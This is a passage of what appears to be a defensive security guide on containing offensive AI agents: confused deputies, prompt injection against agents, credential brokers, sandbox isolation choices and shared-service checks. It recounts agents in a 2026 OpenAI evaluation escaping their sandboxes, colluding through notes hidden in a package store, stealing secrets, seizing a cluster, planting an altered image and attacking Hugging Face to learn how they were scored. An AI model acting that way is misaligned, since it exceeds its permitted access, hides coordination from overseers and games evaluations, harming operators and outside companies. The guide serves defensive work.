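An agent can also end up using its credentials for somebody else. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with an example from the computer company Tymshare. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder and which that user had no permission to change. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the request and overwrote the billing records. The system had no way to tell that this permission was meant only for saving usage statistics.

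An offensive agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads text from a target. Whoever controls the target may have no access to the agent's credentials, but can write something that leads the agent to use them. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, explains that these attacks work because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from the other text they read. Offensive agents are especially exposed because they have to read what hostile systems send them, and a planted instruction can look exactly like the lead they are searching for.

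This also applies when the owner of a network tests their own systems, because those systems hold text from outsiders, such as support requests and uploaded files, and a real intruder may already be inside.

### How often targets have taken control of agents

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used prompt injection as a defence. They placed a decoy service beside a real weakness on three easy practice machines. In some runs, an agent that broke into the decoy received an instruction to open a connection that gave the defenders control of the agent's own machine. In others, the instruction sent the agent into endless fake folders. The defence worked in about 95% of runs against three agents, which used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents succeeded in fewer than 3% of the runs, although they usually succeeded without the defence.

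Those models are now old. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a web server they controlled to attack agents built with the CAI framework. They wrote 14 variants of the attack and tried each ten times against unprotected agents. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91%) succeeded, taking about 20 seconds on average. In one demonstration, the agent sent the server its environment variables, which included an API key, a credential that software uses to identify itself to an online service.

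Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added a set of defences, including filters on what the agent read and wrote, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The filters were tested only against attacks their designers already knew, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle a variant beyond the 14 tested. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to create ways around it.

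In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) used a decoy that led the agent to believe the target required an API key, so that the agent would supply its own. They tested eight publicly available agents, each with two models and three repeats, for a total of 48 runs. The decoy obtained the agent's key in nine runs (19%).

The studies used different agents and tried to make them do different things, so the results don't show that agents have become five times safer since 2025. In *AgentTrap*, only CAI and PentestAgent gave up their keys, in nine of their 12 combined runs. CAI did so even though its model was instructed to check the target's replies for malicious content.

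The other agents kept their keys for different reasons. Three of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another, Strix, runs its attack tools in a sandbox that cannot reach the process holding the key, so the tools had no key to give away. A model's ability to spot one trick is poor evidence that it will spot the next, but an approver can check before a run that an agent's attack tools cannot reach its key.

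Deception can also work without any planted instruction. *Rouxii* (2026) summarises a study by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, who reported protecting all eleven of their practice machines with decoys and traps, mostly without prompt injection. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 225 pairs of runs across five models, with some of the target's replies altered in one run of each pair. When the altered replies hid the evidence of one successful attack, the agents took a median of 14 more actions and still never produced a properly supported finding. A filter that searches for hidden instructions would miss false replies of this kind because they contain none.

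*Trustworthy Agentic AI* reviews studies of defences that reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't remove it. An approver should therefore assume that whoever controls the target may take control of the agent, and ask what the agent's credentials would let them do. They may be able to do very little if the agent has only a login for the target, but if it also has a key to the company's file store, they may be able to read the store.

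### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the thieves infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and the AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy containers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that launched the theft.

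This looks like borrowed authority, because the thieves started with one employee's access and went through a tool the company trusted to get two others' access. The tool was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense if it had permissions on the engineers' devices that the first employee lacked, and used them at the thieves' request. If the thieves broke into the tool itself, this was an ordinary compromise of a powerful system.

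The press accounts don't settle whether someone broke into the tool or misled it with text. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which would fit either reading. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, which suggests a break-in. The case is therefore better evidence that internal AI tools can extend an intruder's access than that someone misled this one with text.

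Much of the rest was a failure of least privilege. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, pointed to reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions. ITPro reports that Binance had already replaced the credentials of one of the two engineers in June, after an earlier infection. The new credentials didn't help once the thieves had another way to reach that engineer.

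### Dummy secrets, short-lived credentials and brokers

A dummy secret looks like a credential but gives no access to any real system. It is nearly always the right choice for the target in an evaluation, because an agent can steal and use the password to an invented company's database just as it would a real one. Generating new random values for every run avoids the risk that someone has used a working password as a dummy.

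Dummy credentials don't stop an agent from using real ones that it inherits or finds. An agent with outbound network access may also try a dummy credential on a real service. The login should fail, but it is still an unauthorised attempt, and repeated failures can lock a real user out of their account. In a penetration test, dummy credentials also can't show what a real employee's account would give access to.

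The owner can create a short-lived credential for the task. AWS recommends using test credentials only for testing, keeping them in a secure store and replacing them after each assessment. Once a credential expires, it is useless to anyone who finds it in an old log. But expiry doesn't limit what an agent does before then, and OpenAI's agents used an administrator's token to get a lasting account within minutes.

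Short-lived credentials are harder to use on long runs. A credential that covered a typical run on AISI's Zero Energy range would have to last most of a day. A shorter one could be renewed repeatedly, but the program that renews it needs its own credential. That program should run outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't renew its own access. The owner should still revoke the agent's credential when the run ends, in case it hasn't expired.

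A broker keeps the credential away from the agent. The agent sends the broker a request without the credential. The broker checks the request against a list of what it allows, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the response. The agent then has no credential to write in a log, post for other agents or hand to a hostile target. NVIDIA uses "broker" more loosely, for a service that supplies short-lived tokens on demand. If those tokens enter the sandbox, the agent can copy them before they expire.

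Even a strict broker lets the agent misuse any action on the list. If the list includes deleting files, the agent can delete them by mistake or because a target has misled it. In the second case the broker becomes another confused deputy, since it uses its own authority to carry out a request that began with the target. A broker that allows everything its credential permits gives the agent nearly the same power during the run as the credential itself would.

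A broker's responses can also contain secrets. If the broker lets the agent read a configuration file, the agent will also get any password in that file. The broker must also limit where it sends each credential, because a server that receives a credential can keep it or send it back. OpenAI reports that its agents captured some tokens by getting a service to send them back. An agent that breaks into the broker gains every credential stored there, so the broker should run on a separate machine and hold only the credentials that the current run needs.

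Different options suit different credentials in the same run. For an evaluation, the payroll company could use dummy credentials throughout the target and put the key for the model behind a broker. For a penetration test, it could give the agent a short-lived login for the invented employee, because part of the test is how the file store handles that login. Anything the agent needs only to operate, such as access to a store of tools, could go through the broker.

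The company also has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if it finds a real credential on the target. The cautious rule is that the agent reports the credential and waits for a person to approve its use, and the environment blocks any use before then. NVIDIA advises against saving approvals of risky actions for reuse, because one legitimate approval would also cover later misuse. It also warns that people who get many approval requests start to accept them without checking. The rule therefore works best when the agent has few enough routes to real systems that it rarely needs approval.

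## Choosing what shares a machine with the agent

An agent with no useful credentials of its own can still get some by taking over the machine it runs on, because it can then access everything held by the other workloads on it. The approver has to decide which other workloads may run on that machine and what kind of barrier should separate them from the agent.

### What neighbours share

Anyone who controls the kernel that containers share can read the memory of every program on the machine. Encrypting the salary database therefore wouldn't protect it from an agent with that control, because payroll has to decrypt the records in memory to use them. The bank credential is also in memory whenever payroll sends a payment.

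Containers built from the same files can share one copy of them in the page cache, the part of memory where the kernel keeps recently used files. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026), the software company Red Hat reports a test of a published kernel flaw that let an ordinary program alter the cached copy without permission. One container used the flaw to change a file, and another on the same machine then read the changed version. If payroll's container shared a program file with the agent's, the agent could use such a flaw to change what payroll runs without first taking over the host.

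The host's disk holds the containers' files and logs, and often credentials the cluster has delivered to them. An intruder can read a copy of the disk elsewhere. According to OpenAI, one of its agents created a container on 19 July 2026 and attached a clone of a worker machine's disk to it.

Other workloads on the machine may also share its cloud identity, as the workers at Hugging Face did. In a cluster, each machine runs a kubelet, a program that starts and stops containers on the cluster's instructions. Whoever controls the machine controls its kubelet and can use the kubelet's credential to get information from the cluster.

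An agent can also affect other runs of the same evaluation that share its machine. Late on 19 July, an OpenAI agent took over the connection points of its target container, which other agents were also using. After that, the other agents' results may no longer have measured what the evaluator intended.

### Four ways to separate them

An agent can escape an ordinary container through a kernel flaw or a mistake in the container's settings. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that frontier models can escape badly configured or unpatched containers, and that one 2026 model had become too capable for their benchmark to measure.

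Some operators put a filter between the container and the kernel. The best-known filter, gVisor, intercepts the container's requests to the kernel and handles many of them itself. To escape the container, an agent then has to exploit a flaw in the filter or in the smaller part of the kernel that the filter still uses. NVIDIA prefers this setup to an ordinary container but warns that its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualisation.

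A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel but only a few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and exposes less software to attack. Firecracker and Kata Containers are commonly used to run workloads this way.

The strongest option is to give the agent a dedicated machine in its own cloud account. A dedicated machine in the company's main account may still have an identity with permissions over payroll data. A separate account has its own identities and permissions, but its virtual machines may share hardware with other customers' unless the company pays for a dedicated machine.

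| Where the agent runs | What could let it reach a neighbour on the same hardware | What still connects it to other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | A kernel flaw or a mistake in the container's settings | The network, the machine's identity, the kubelet and any credentials supplied |
| Container with a filtered kernel interface | A flaw in the filter or in the part of the kernel behind it | The same connections |
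| Lightweight virtual machine | A flaw in the hypervisor or the processor | The network, any credentials supplied and the systems that manage the virtual machine |
| Dedicated machine in its own account | No neighbouring workload is there to reach | The network, any credentials supplied and the cloud provider's management systems |

### What separation costs

Separation adds relatively little to the time an agent takes to finish a task. *Airlock* (2026) compared a hardened sandbox with a baseline that used the same agent software, model and policies. Local work took 33% longer in the sandbox, at 20.7 seconds per task instead of 15.5. The whole task took only 7% longer, at 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, because model calls took up more than 70% of the time.

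Measurements of the separate methods show a similar pattern. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. A single model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Firecracker virtual machines start in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026).

Even an ordinary container can slow a program down. In one database test in *Sandlock* (2026), a program in Docker, the most widely used container software, handled about 76% as many requests as it did directly on the machine. Any of these barriers would slow an agent that spends hours compiling programs or guessing passwords more than one that mostly waits for a model.

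The financial cost depends on how many agents run at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One of its machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 lightweight virtual machines, and the platform has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once. At those maximum densities, 380,000 sandboxes would need about 119 machines if they were all containers, or 475 if they were all virtual machines.

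DeepSeek therefore uses containers for most software-engineering tasks, but recommends virtual machines for security tasks despite the extra cost. For a company that runs one agent, or even fifty, it hardly matters that fewer virtual machines than containers fit on a host.

Dedicated hardware costs more than shared hardware. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) put the cheapest dedicated servers at $323 a month from AWS and $444 from Microsoft's Azure, more than ten times the cost of running the same workload on a shared service that charges only for use.

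### Strangers on the same hardware

Sharing hardware with an attacker was a risk long before offensive AI agents existed. Cloud providers commonly run several customers' virtual machines on the same hardware. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tested whether an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same hardware as a chosen victim's in Amazon's cloud, and what the attacker could learn from there.

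"Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud" (2009) reported patterns in Amazon's network addresses that showed roughly where a virtual machine was likely to be. When the researchers spent a few dollars to launch 20 virtual machines soon after a victim's had started, at least one landed on the same hardware about 40% of the time. A cruder attempt launched 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and put them on the same hardware as 141 of 1,686 public web servers.

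Ristenpart and colleagues then observed neighbouring virtual machines without breaking into them. Virtual machines on the same hardware can share the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory, so activity in one affects how quickly another can read its own data. On Amazon's live service, the researchers used these delays to tell whether a neighbour was busy and to distinguish different rates of web traffic. On their own test machine, they also timed a neighbour's keystrokes, missing about 5% of them. Such timings can help an attacker guess a password. They did not extract encryption keys, which they considered possible but harder.

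Amazon's reply, *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (AWS, 2009), announced safeguards against the mapping technique. It dismissed the observation results as coming from a laboratory whose configuration didn't match Amazon's cloud. That objection was fair for the keystroke results but not for the measurements of load and web traffic, which came from Amazon's own machines. An Amazon spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review that the safeguards were in place but would not disclose the details.

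Ristenpart and colleagues called renting machines that no other customer uses "the only foolproof solution". A customer who fills those machines efficiently pays for at most one machine's worth of unused space. That cost is minor for large customers, but a company with a single small workload pays for a mostly empty machine.

The safeguards against mapping did not end the problem across the industry. Shao and colleagues placed programs from different accounts on the same machine in Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running customers' short programs. They studied only this placement, which an attacker would need before trying to observe or steal anything.

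Later research showed that a neighbour could steal keys too. *Rain* (2026), a paper from the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, demonstrates an attack in which someone who rents a virtual machine on Google Cloud can identify the neighbours and extract a web server's cryptographic key. The attack combines two kinds of processor weakness that had been known since January 2018 and already had defences. It takes 15 hours on average, even without detailed knowledge of the host or the victim.

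CyberScoop reports that the researchers worked on dedicated hosts to avoid harming real customers. AWS's defences limited the leak on its cloud to non-sensitive data about the host, and both companies have since patched the flaw.

A typical run on AISI's Zero Energy range lasts about as long as an attack like this, so an agent could have enough time for one. VUSec says such attacks require expert knowledge of processor design, but an agent may need less expertise if it can adapt a published attack, as OpenAI's agents did with a kernel flaw on 19 July.

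### Azurescape

Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* (2021) describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks started in one customer's container and gained full control of a cluster shared by many customers. The cluster belonged to Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that ran customers' containers. Some of the service's clusters used Kubernetes, and in these Microsoft gave each customer a separate virtual machine.

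The researchers first escaped their container through a published flaw in the software that started it. Microsoft was still using a version of that software released in October 2016. This gave them root on the virtual machine, but theirs was the only customer container there, and requests to neighbouring machines failed, probably because of a firewall. Microsoft had designed the service to tolerate a customer getting this far.

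But the cluster still had to manage that virtual machine. When a customer asked to run a command in a container, a central service passed the request to the machine's kubelet and included its own access token, which the kubelet didn't need. The researchers controlled the machine, so they could read the token and use it to run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that held the cluster's control software. They could therefore control the whole cluster, which had about 120 machines and 100 groups of customer containers, without attacking the hypervisor.

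Microsoft stopped the service from sending its token. Unit 42 then found a second route to the same result. A compromised machine gave the central service false information about the machine's address, so the service sent a command to the cluster's control software instead. This made the service a confused deputy. Microsoft fixed the flaw by making the service check the address. Unit 42 knew of no real attacker who had used either route.

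Updating the old software would have blocked the first step, at least until someone found another flaw. The management service did more damage, because it let an attacker who had compromised one customer's virtual machine compromise everyone else's containers too.

### OpenAI's hosts in July 2026

On 9 July, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI says a second agent independently did the same that night. Two separate successes in one day suggest that the barrier inside the virtual machine was weak.

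OpenAI reports no escape from the virtual machine to the physical host, so the virtual machine seems to have protected the other systems on that host. The second agent had full control of its virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it when it tried to reach the internet. It got out only by exploiting the package store, a network service that the environment was allowed to use.

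Ten days later, agents took over a host from inside one of the package store's containers. They noticed that the machine's kernel had a recently published flaw, found an existing attack, adapted it to that machine and used it to leave the container. By 15:59 UTC they had root on the worker node. According to OpenAI's timeline, 36 minutes later an agent used stolen cluster authority to create a powerful container with access to a host's files.

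The agents gained full administrative control of the Kubernetes cluster. They also obtained tokens for the cloud services that managed OpenAI's secrets and identities, and for the system that built its software. They used these credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic, and may have exposed a small part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet.

A patched kernel would have blocked that attack on the node, but it would probably not have protected the 956 stored secrets. According to the timeline, agents had read them by 14:43 using credentials taken from a compromised worker's files, more than an hour before they gained root on the node.

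The agents escaped from the package store's container, so a stronger sandbox around each agent would not have protected the store's host. An approver should ask how each service the agent can use is separated from whatever else runs on its host, since an agent that takes over the service may also get onto the host.

OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster and now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. It also adds two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that takes over its sandbox and switches off the inner layer still has to get past the outer one.

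On 9 July, one of the agents also gained root inside a customer's container at Modal, a company that runs customers' programs in the cloud. The agent got in through an application that the customer had put online without requiring a login. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way."

OpenAI does not say whether the agents tried to leave that container, so the case is only modest evidence that Modal's barrier would withstand an attack. The barrier did not protect Hugging Face, because the container could still send traffic to the internet.

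### What a virtual machine leaves open

Running the agent in a virtual machine protects other workloads on the same host, apart from the remaining risk of a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor. It does little to protect systems the agent can reach over the network or with a credential, so the approver still needs to consider those.

Red Hat tested this by running the same coding agent in a lightweight virtual machine, under NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts outgoing traffic and file access, and with both together. In each setup, it tried the page-cache attack on the kernel and tried to send secrets out over the network. The virtual machine alone stopped only the kernel attack, OpenShell alone stopped only the leak, and the combination stopped both.

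Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and tried only one attack of each kind, so its test is weak evidence of how well either barrier would stop other attacks. The finding that each barrier stops a different kind of attack is still convincing, because this kind of virtual machine separates kernels but does not check where network traffic goes.

The test didn't cover one weakness of the combined arrangement. OpenShell runs inside the virtual machine and shares its kernel with the agent, so an agent that took over the kernel might be able to disable the network filter, although it would still be confined to the virtual machine. The main network filter should therefore run outside the agent's virtual machine.

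In the earlier calculation of how far a compromise spreads, a virtual machine lowers *q*, the chance that compromising a service also compromises its host. It doesn't reduce the number of working credentials stored in each service.

A virtual machine also doesn't by itself stop the agent from slowing other workloads on the same physical machine, a form of attack that MIT Technology Review described in 2009. Limits on the agent's processor and memory use reduce this risk, and a dedicated machine removes it.

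### Where the payroll company should run its agent

For an evaluation, the payroll company should rent a dedicated machine in a separate cloud account and keep it out of the cluster that runs payroll. This protects payroll from slowdowns on the agent's host and from kernel and processor flaws there, including unpublished ones. At $323 to $444 a month, the machine probably costs much less than investigating one possible theft of salary records.

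The separate account limits what the machine's credentials can access. The machine's identity should have no permissions in the company's main account, so an agent that takes over the machine gains no permissions over payroll's data. Keeping the machine out of payroll's cluster avoids the kind of management connection that the Azurescape attack used.

Each run should still have its own lightweight virtual machine on the dedicated machine, so that runs don't interfere with one another and the company can delete the virtual machine afterwards. The software that directs the agent and stores its logs should run elsewhere. Huang and colleagues describe a similar division at DeepSeek, which keeps its trusted training servers and its sandboxes on separate networks with one permitted route between them.

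If the company can't justify a dedicated machine, the next best choice is an ordinary rented virtual machine in the separate account. The agent would then share a physical machine with other customers of the cloud provider. The risk to those customers is probably small, because large providers design their services to withstand hostile customers, but those sharing the machine haven't agreed to that risk. The company should check that the provider's terms allow offensive agents.

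A lightweight virtual machine on the payroll host is a weaker choice, because it saves little money and leaves the agent beside the company's most sensitive data. An approver should not let the agent run in an ordinary container on that host, even if the host is fully patched, because researchers keep finding kernel flaws. OpenAI's agents used a published kernel flaw on a machine that nobody had patched in time.

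A penetration test also needs the agent on a separate machine, but for a different reason. The agent has to reach the payroll system over the network, so a separate machine can't keep the two apart. But if the agent starts on payroll's host, it may reach the salary records through something else running there, a route that a real intruder would never have had. If it starts on a separate machine, it has to use a route through the company's network, which the company can then fix.

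## Checking the services that agents share

Agents on separate machines may still be able to communicate through a service they share. Suppose the payroll company runs fifty agents in fifty virtual machines, none of which can contact another or the internet. The agents need software for their tasks, so the company lets each virtual machine contact a package store, a service that keeps copies of software packages and downloads new ones from the internet on request. If one agent can save a file in the store and another can read it, the two can communicate without breaking out of their virtual machines. Likewise, an agent has internet access if it can get the store to download from any address.

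OpenAI calls this kind of route transitive because the traffic leaves through another system. A firewall around the virtual machine doesn't help, since only permitted traffic to the store crosses it.

A shared service can spread a compromise by holding credentials, relaying requests outward, carrying data between workloads, or supplying altered software to a neighbouring workload. Package stores, caches, log collectors and identity services can each do more than one of these. The package store that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 did all four.

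### Notes in the package store

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store sold by JFrog. Research workloads could install software from it without contacting public download sites, which was a reasonable precaution. Many of these workloads used the same credential.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required files from Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to fetch the files through Artifactory, but it saved a file there in the process. Another agent had done the same earlier, and OpenAI has traced one such file back to 20 April.

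Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking others to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and used the shared credential to add notes of their own.

Artifactory also did not separate its users. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the incident by an outside evaluation group, reports that agents could notice what others were installing even before any of them tried to communicate.

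On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. They exploited server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets someone make a server send a request they could not send themselves. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. The same weakness can also give access to a server's internal interfaces, which often accept requests that they would refuse from outside. On 12 June, an agent made Artifactory send a request to one of its own internal interfaces, but the agent learned only the software's version.

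Standard severity ratings can understate how serious a flaw like this is in a sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let a user with read access make Artifactory fetch unintended addresses and return the results. It is rated medium, at 6.5 out of 10. That may be fair for an ordinary company, whose staff can already use the internet, but in a sandbox whose only way out is the package store, the same flaw defeats the network isolation.

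The agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, and three days later they were running their own add-ons inside it. Their heavy use of the service made it unavailable late on 4 July.

### Why rebuilding the store was not enough

OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt copy running early the next morning. It removed the shared credential from the research workloads, blocked the functions with known flaws and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the notes. Agents tried three times on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new copy and failed, so the repair would have seemed to work. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new copy came online, an agent loaded a page from a public bug tracker.

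The route had depended on more than the credential. The sandboxes could still contact the store, and the store could still contact the internet, so the agents needed only another flaw in the store's software. They found one that JFrog did not know about.

On the afternoon of 8 July, an agent also began leaving messages in a new way, by writing them in folder names. Artifactory let agents create folders without logging in, so removing the credential didn't prevent this. Removing it may even have made the agents harder to tell apart, because workloads still had to install packages and would have had to do so anonymously. ToolsLib (2026) notes that JFrog leaves anonymous access off by default and recommends against turning it on. It would have been better to replace the credential with a separate one for each run, with permission only to download.

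Neither the rebuild nor deleting the old messages changed the models, so neither could undo what training had reinforced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unapproved communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Agents running on that model set up the new message board in July.

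JFrog draws a different lesson in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), arguing that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. It says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repair matters, especially once a flaw is public, but a patch can only fix a flaw that someone has reported, and the agents got back online through an unreported one.

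Later events also showed the risk of relying on patches. In late August, JFrog disclosed another critical flaw, which could let an intruder bypass Artifactory's login and gain administrative access. It affected the version that contained July's fixes, so owners who had promptly updated were exposed again. The Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), a Canadian government notice, said in September that attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

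OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but by 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The case also shows less about smaller tests because it involved so much computing. JFrog puts the total for the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours (a GPU is the kind of processor that runs AI models). A company that runs one agent for an afternoon gives it far fewer chances to discover an unknown flaw, though the agent can still use a published flaw in a store that nobody has updated.

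### The unsolved tasks in ExploitGym

Most of the agents on the message board were stuck on tasks from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Its 898 tasks are built from real software flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 concern the Linux kernel.

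Each task gives the agent the flawed software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The input might only crash the program. The agent has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorized code, and then retrieve a flag. Under the published rules, the flag counts only if the agent used the flaw it was given.

Some flaws can cause a crash but never give an attacker anything more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may therefore be impossible and that they do not have a working solution for every task. An advantage of having no published solutions is that a model cannot have memorised them. With a two-hour limit per task, their best model solved 157 tasks. All their runs together, including some with a six-hour limit, solved 239.

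Their results already showed that agents may look for another route when the intended one is closed. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, but it got 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it had been given. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent had come across an easier flaw nearby. In a few, it had decided that the given flaw could not be exploited and looked for another. All of this happened inside software the agent had permission to attack, but an agent that can reach a package store could look for flaws there too.

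OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

This does not prove that impossibility alone made the agents look elsewhere, because hard tasks also keep an agent working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. The two causes probably reinforce each other, since an agent that gives up early has little time to explore. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. Those models solved only 7 and 12 tasks, so an evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do has a reason to want it to keep trying.

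Removing the unsolved tasks would reduce the pressure, but those are also the tasks that could distinguish a stronger model. An evaluator can keep them and accept a well-supported report that a task is impossible as a valid result. OpenAI now similarly rewards its models in training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. Its later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

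OpenAI's summary partly supports METR's view. It reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag but believed it would not be enough to pass. Those agents had little reason to steal the flag again. With hundreds of agents involved, both motives were probably present, and some agents seem to have joined mainly to help the others.

The difference matters because keeping solutions off the internet would not deter agents that are trying to find out how the scoring works. But in both accounts the agents were looking for information outside the sandbox, so closing the routes out works whichever account is right.

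### An altered image under a trusted name

The package store could also have let an agent take over other workloads without contacting them. Beginning on 9 July, an agent tried to change what its target, a container, would run. A container starts from an image, which bundles all the files it needs. OpenAI's evaluation fetched these images through Artifactory, which stored copies of them by name.

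The agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory stored these copies. Artifactory fetched an image from an outside account that the agents were using but saved it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. If the agent's target had then started from the altered image, the agent would have controlled the target and could have completed its task.

The agent was pursuing only its own target, but any workload that requested the trusted image could have received the altered one. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the altered image. OpenAI said a target that started or restarted at the wrong moment could have run it automatically. Timing therefore probably did more than any barrier to prevent harm.

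An owner can prevent this kind of substitution by having workloads request an image by its digest instead of its name. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it changes if anyone alters them, and the machine that starts the container can reject an image that doesn't match. The list of approved digests has to be kept outside the store, or an agent that controls the store could change both the image and the list. A matching digest shows only that the image is the one somebody approved, which may itself have been unsafe.

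### A check for each service

An approver can ask the owner to test each shared service from inside an empty sandbox that is set up exactly as it will be for the run. For each kind of service, the table gives one check for the danger that people most easily overlook.

| Service | Danger | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | It supplies altered software to a neighbour | Put a harmless changed package under a familiar name and confirm that other workloads reject it |
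| Cache | It relays requests outward | Request a page from an outside server that the owner controls and confirm that nothing arrives there |
| Log collector | It carries data between workloads | Write a marked line from one sandbox and confirm that no other sandbox can read it |
| Identity service | It gives out credentials | Ask for a token with no credential, then with the agent's own, and confirm that neither request yields more than the run needs |

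The owner should run each check on every service, since one product can do several jobs. Artifactory, for example, was a package store that also cached outside content and issued its own tokens.

Tests of a cache should cover the requests it sends as well as the content it returns. OpenAI had a web cache that gave some workloads controlled access to internet content. On 26 May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, so the cache was forwarding requests that made changes on other companies' systems. A cache for an offensive agent should return only copies stored before the run. If the cache fetches pages live, an agent with read-only access can still send information out by including it in the address it requests.

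If a log collector's search page is open to all users, one agent can read what another has written, along with any credentials in the records. This risk is easy to overlook because collectors seem only to receive data. A sandbox should be able to add records and do nothing else. Collectors and security monitors also tend to run a program on every machine. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included the credentials for its monitoring tool, so the owner should find out whether such credentials only allow sending records or also allow changing settings on the machines.

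The owner of an identity service needs to test whether it refuses invalid requests. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on 26 June because a function for renewing tokens accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a valid one. On 9 July, Artifactory issued year-long tokens to agents without requiring a credential. A simple request without a credential would have exposed this before the run. The agents tried to use the tokens to gain administrator rights, but failed.

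These checks can find wrong settings and known flaws, but they are much weaker against undiscovered flaws. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents escaped.

The approver should therefore also ask what an agent could reach if it took complete control of the service. The owner can answer by giving a trusted tester administrator rights on the service and recording which systems and credentials the tester can reach from there. For Artifactory in early July, that would have included the internet, the key that signed its tokens and the software that other workloads were about to run. Each was a reason to change the design even if Artifactory had no known flaw.

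The most useful change for a package store is to remove its internet access. A separate program, which the agents cannot contact, can download approved packages and copy them in. An agent that takes over the store then cannot use it to reach the internet. If each run also gets its own read-only copy and the owner deletes it afterwards, the agents cannot use the store to leave notes for one another. These measures don't protect against a harmful package that someone approved by mistake, and they require someone to choose the packages in advance.

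### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

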